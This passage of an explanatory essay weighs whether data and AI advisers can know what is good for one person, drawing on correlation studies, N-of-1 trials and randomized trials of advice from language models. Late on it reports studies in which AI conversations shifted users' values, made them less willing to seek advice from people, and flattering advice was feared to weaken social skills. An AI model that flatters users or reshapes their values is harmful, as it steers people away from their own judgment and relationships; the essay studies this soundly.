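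Across the six studies, correlations varied two to four times as much between individuals as between groups, partly because each group correlation pooled the same people on a different occasion and so was bound to be fairly stable. The spread among individuals is better evidence that people differ. Their correlations between worry and depressed mood had a standard deviation of 0.22, whereas chance alone would produce roughly 0.07 with about 130 ratings per person.

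In *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Adolf and Fried reply that group results can still apply to individuals once researchers account for how people differ and how they change. They add that random assignment helps, although it gives the effect on an average person. Fisher and colleagues also measured correlations rather than effects, so their results do not show what would happen to someone's mood if she worried less.

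In *Towards a personalised happiness approach to capturing change in satisfaction*, the psychologist Emorie Beck and three colleagues looked for differences of this kind in life satisfaction, using surveys that had followed 40,074 people in five countries for up to 33 years. According to UC Davis' *The Secret to Happiness Lies Within You, Or Society — Or Both*, people rated their lives as a whole and also their health, income, housing, work and relationships. For some people, changes in these areas came before changes in overall satisfaction. For others, overall satisfaction changed first, as if being content with life made them content with their housing too. Between 41 and 51 per cent showed mainly one of these two patterns, 19 to 26 per cent showed both, and the rest showed no clear link.

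If Ana's satisfaction with life does not depend on her housing, a better flat may do little for her, even if it helps other tenants a lot. The study supports the variation claim, but less firmly than its size suggests. Someone surveyed once a year gives at most 33 ratings, and Beck and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell an individual's pattern from random error. The researchers also did not change anyone's housing to see what would happen.

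A smaller study suggests that the same habit can help some people and not others. *One Size Does Not Make All Happy* (2025) examined people who prioritize activities that make them feel good. This habit was associated with greater happiness in one group, but in the other it had no direct benefit and was indirectly linked to less happiness. The study used 2,251 short surveys from 167 people, or about 13 each, which is not much evidence for deciding which group a person belongs to.

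### Trials on one person

Some effects on a single person can be found by experiment. In Holland's example, someone who flicks a light switch on and off sees both outcomes in the same room, and can reasonably conclude that the switch controls the light. She has to assume that the room stays the same between tries and that one try does not affect the next.

Doctors use the same idea in N-of-1 trials, in which one patient alternates between periods with and without a treatment. *Individual-centric N-of-1 trials* used this method to study how giving up alcohol affected mood. Ana could use it to find out whether she needs an hour alone after work. Each afternoon she would toss a coin to decide whether to take the hour, and at bedtime she would rate her evening out of ten.

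She would need patience. If her ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 and she tries 20 evenings of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

1.2 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.38

An average gain of 0.6 points could then easily be luck. With 80 evenings of each kind, the standard error falls to 0.19, and the same gain would be convincing. An app could toss the coin and keep the records, so Ana might learn something about herself that neither she nor anyone else knew.

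This method does not suit moving house. According to *The development of a set of key points to aid clinicians*, the effect must start soon enough to measure within one period and wear off before the next. Loneliness in a new district may take months to develop. If Ana then moved back, she might find another tenant in her flat and someone else minding the neighbours' children. *N-of-1 trials* recommends the method for lasting conditions, such as chronic pain, and advises against it for problems that seldom occur. Ana could stay with a friend across the city for a month to learn about the bus and the noise, but she would not learn how she would feel after two years.

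### What advice from AI has done for people

Even when a decision cannot be repeated, researchers can test whether people with an adviser do better on average. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with 2,302 British adults. Participants chose health, career or relationships as a topic and answered questions about it. Most then discussed a problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a randomly chosen control group talked to it about their hobbies. Among those who discussed a problem, the researchers also varied the model's instructions, including whether it received the participant's personal details and earlier answers.

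Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of people who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group, who had also picked up suggestions. More than 60 per cent followed the advice even when it was about something consequential or hard to reverse.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one measure of well-being. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so any average benefit over talking about hobbies was probably very small. Giving the model personal details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. It also raised later well-being slightly, but only to the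 level of the control group.

People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't. This was equally true of the hobby group, so it may only mean that people who are ready to change something both act on suggestions and feel better.

Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. Luettgau and colleagues tested one session with a model released in 2024, and they filtered out potentially harmful replies. They took the personal details from questionnaires, not from months of conversation, and relied on participants' own reports of what they had done.

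A later experiment gives some reason to doubt such reports. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants had a chance of winning £97 and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither the AI's nor the human's changed how much they chose to give. People may be less open to advice about generosity than about a problem they want to solve, so this does not refute the earlier result.

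In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a language model for five days. One version of the model received summaries of their earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third received no information about them. Personal information made no difference to how close people felt to the model or how useful they found it. Both ratings rose over the five days in every group, and people also became more willing to take the advice. The study did not measure lasting well-being.

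*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long trial that compared AI that tried to build a relationship with the user with AI that avoided doing so. The friendlier version made people feel about 2.5 percentage points more positive during conversations, but this benefit shrank with repetition, and there was no detectable difference in emotional or social health. An app that pleases Ana every evening may therefore not improve her life as a whole.

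Purpose-built systems may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found in a six-week trial that a well-being app called Flourish increased American students' positive feelings and sense of belonging and reduced their loneliness. The standardized effects on loneliness and belonging were only 0.03 and 0.04, too small for most students to notice.

### Why data might still miss a person's good

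Some facts that matter to Ana's life are missing only because nobody recorded them, such as the fact that a neighbour looks in on her mother on Thursdays. More data would help if someone knew what to collect, but conversation is usually better because Ana can mention things that no questionnaire asks about. No conversation could recover how she would have rated the life she did not lead, so the best substitute is records of similar tenants.

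Other facts don't exist until the person is in the situation. Whether Ana will become friends with the woman next door to the new flat depends on a meeting that has not happened. Even if records showed that a third of new tenants make a close friend within a year, neither the office nor Ana could know in advance whether she will. Once she has moved, she can say how it is going, but that helps only if she can still change course. The office would therefore do better to hold her old flat for three months than to spend the same money on a more detailed file.

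What is good for Ana may also change as she does. When her mother dies or her lungs get worse, years of accurate records may no longer show what would help her. Newer data or asking her again would help. But if the change alters what she values, as becoming a parent might, the new data and her answers will show what she values now, not whether her old values should still count.

The hardest case is advice that changes the person who takes it. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 adults wrote advice about other people's dilemmas. Some first talked a dilemma over with a language model, while others read a fixed AI-written reply. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards values with a more personal focus. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial, people in two of the three groups became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Every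 group used the AI, so a week of thinking about difficult relationships may have caused some of this. In a Stanford report (2026), the researcher Cheng worries that flattering advice will weaken people's social skills by making it easy to avoid friction with others.

If Ana's adviser gradually led her to rely less on her neighbours, her later answers would make the move look better for her than it had before. More data from Ana would only confirm that impression, and more conversation with the adviser might change her further. Researchers could detect the change by comparing people who had the adviser with people who did not, but the comparison would not show whether the change was good for them.

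### What such a system would have to beat

None of this shows that Ana would judge better than a machine, because she cannot see both of her outcomes either. She has only one life to learn from, while a system that advised millions of people could learn how thousands of moves turned out and ask her about the details that had mattered. It could also observe her routines, run small trials with her, and ask about particular evenings until it found what she had been unable to say. It would often be wrong, but it would only have to be wrong less often than she is, and people make large errors in predicting how they will feel.

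Some evidence supports parts of this case. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) found that leading language models gave better single replies to questions about well-being than members of the public did. The interviews with nurses showed that unhurried questioning can bring out knowledge people did not know how to state. The disappointing trials mostly tested short conversations, and the models knew much less about the participants than an assistant might learn over several years.

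But better replies do not necessarily lead to better lives, and nobody has yet shown that such a system improves large decisions. Fortunately, researchers can test this without seeing both of anyone's outcomes. Imagine that 3,000 tenants have to choose between two flats, and that the office divides them at random into three groups. These are invented results two years later:

| Who decides | Average life satisfaction out of 10 |
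|---|---|
| The tenant alone | 6.1 |
| The system | 6.3 |
| The tenant, after talking to the system | 6.5 |

If ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 1,000 is about 0.09. The system's lead of 0.2 over tenants who decided alone would then be modest evidence against the access claim. The further gain in the last group would suggest that tenants knew something the system had not drawn out, or that they were happier for having chosen. To separate these explanations, the office could ask tenants in the second group which flat they would have picked, and check whether those who disagreed with the system fared worse than the rest. This would still be only weak evidence, because people may be unhappy with a decision simply because they disagreed with it.
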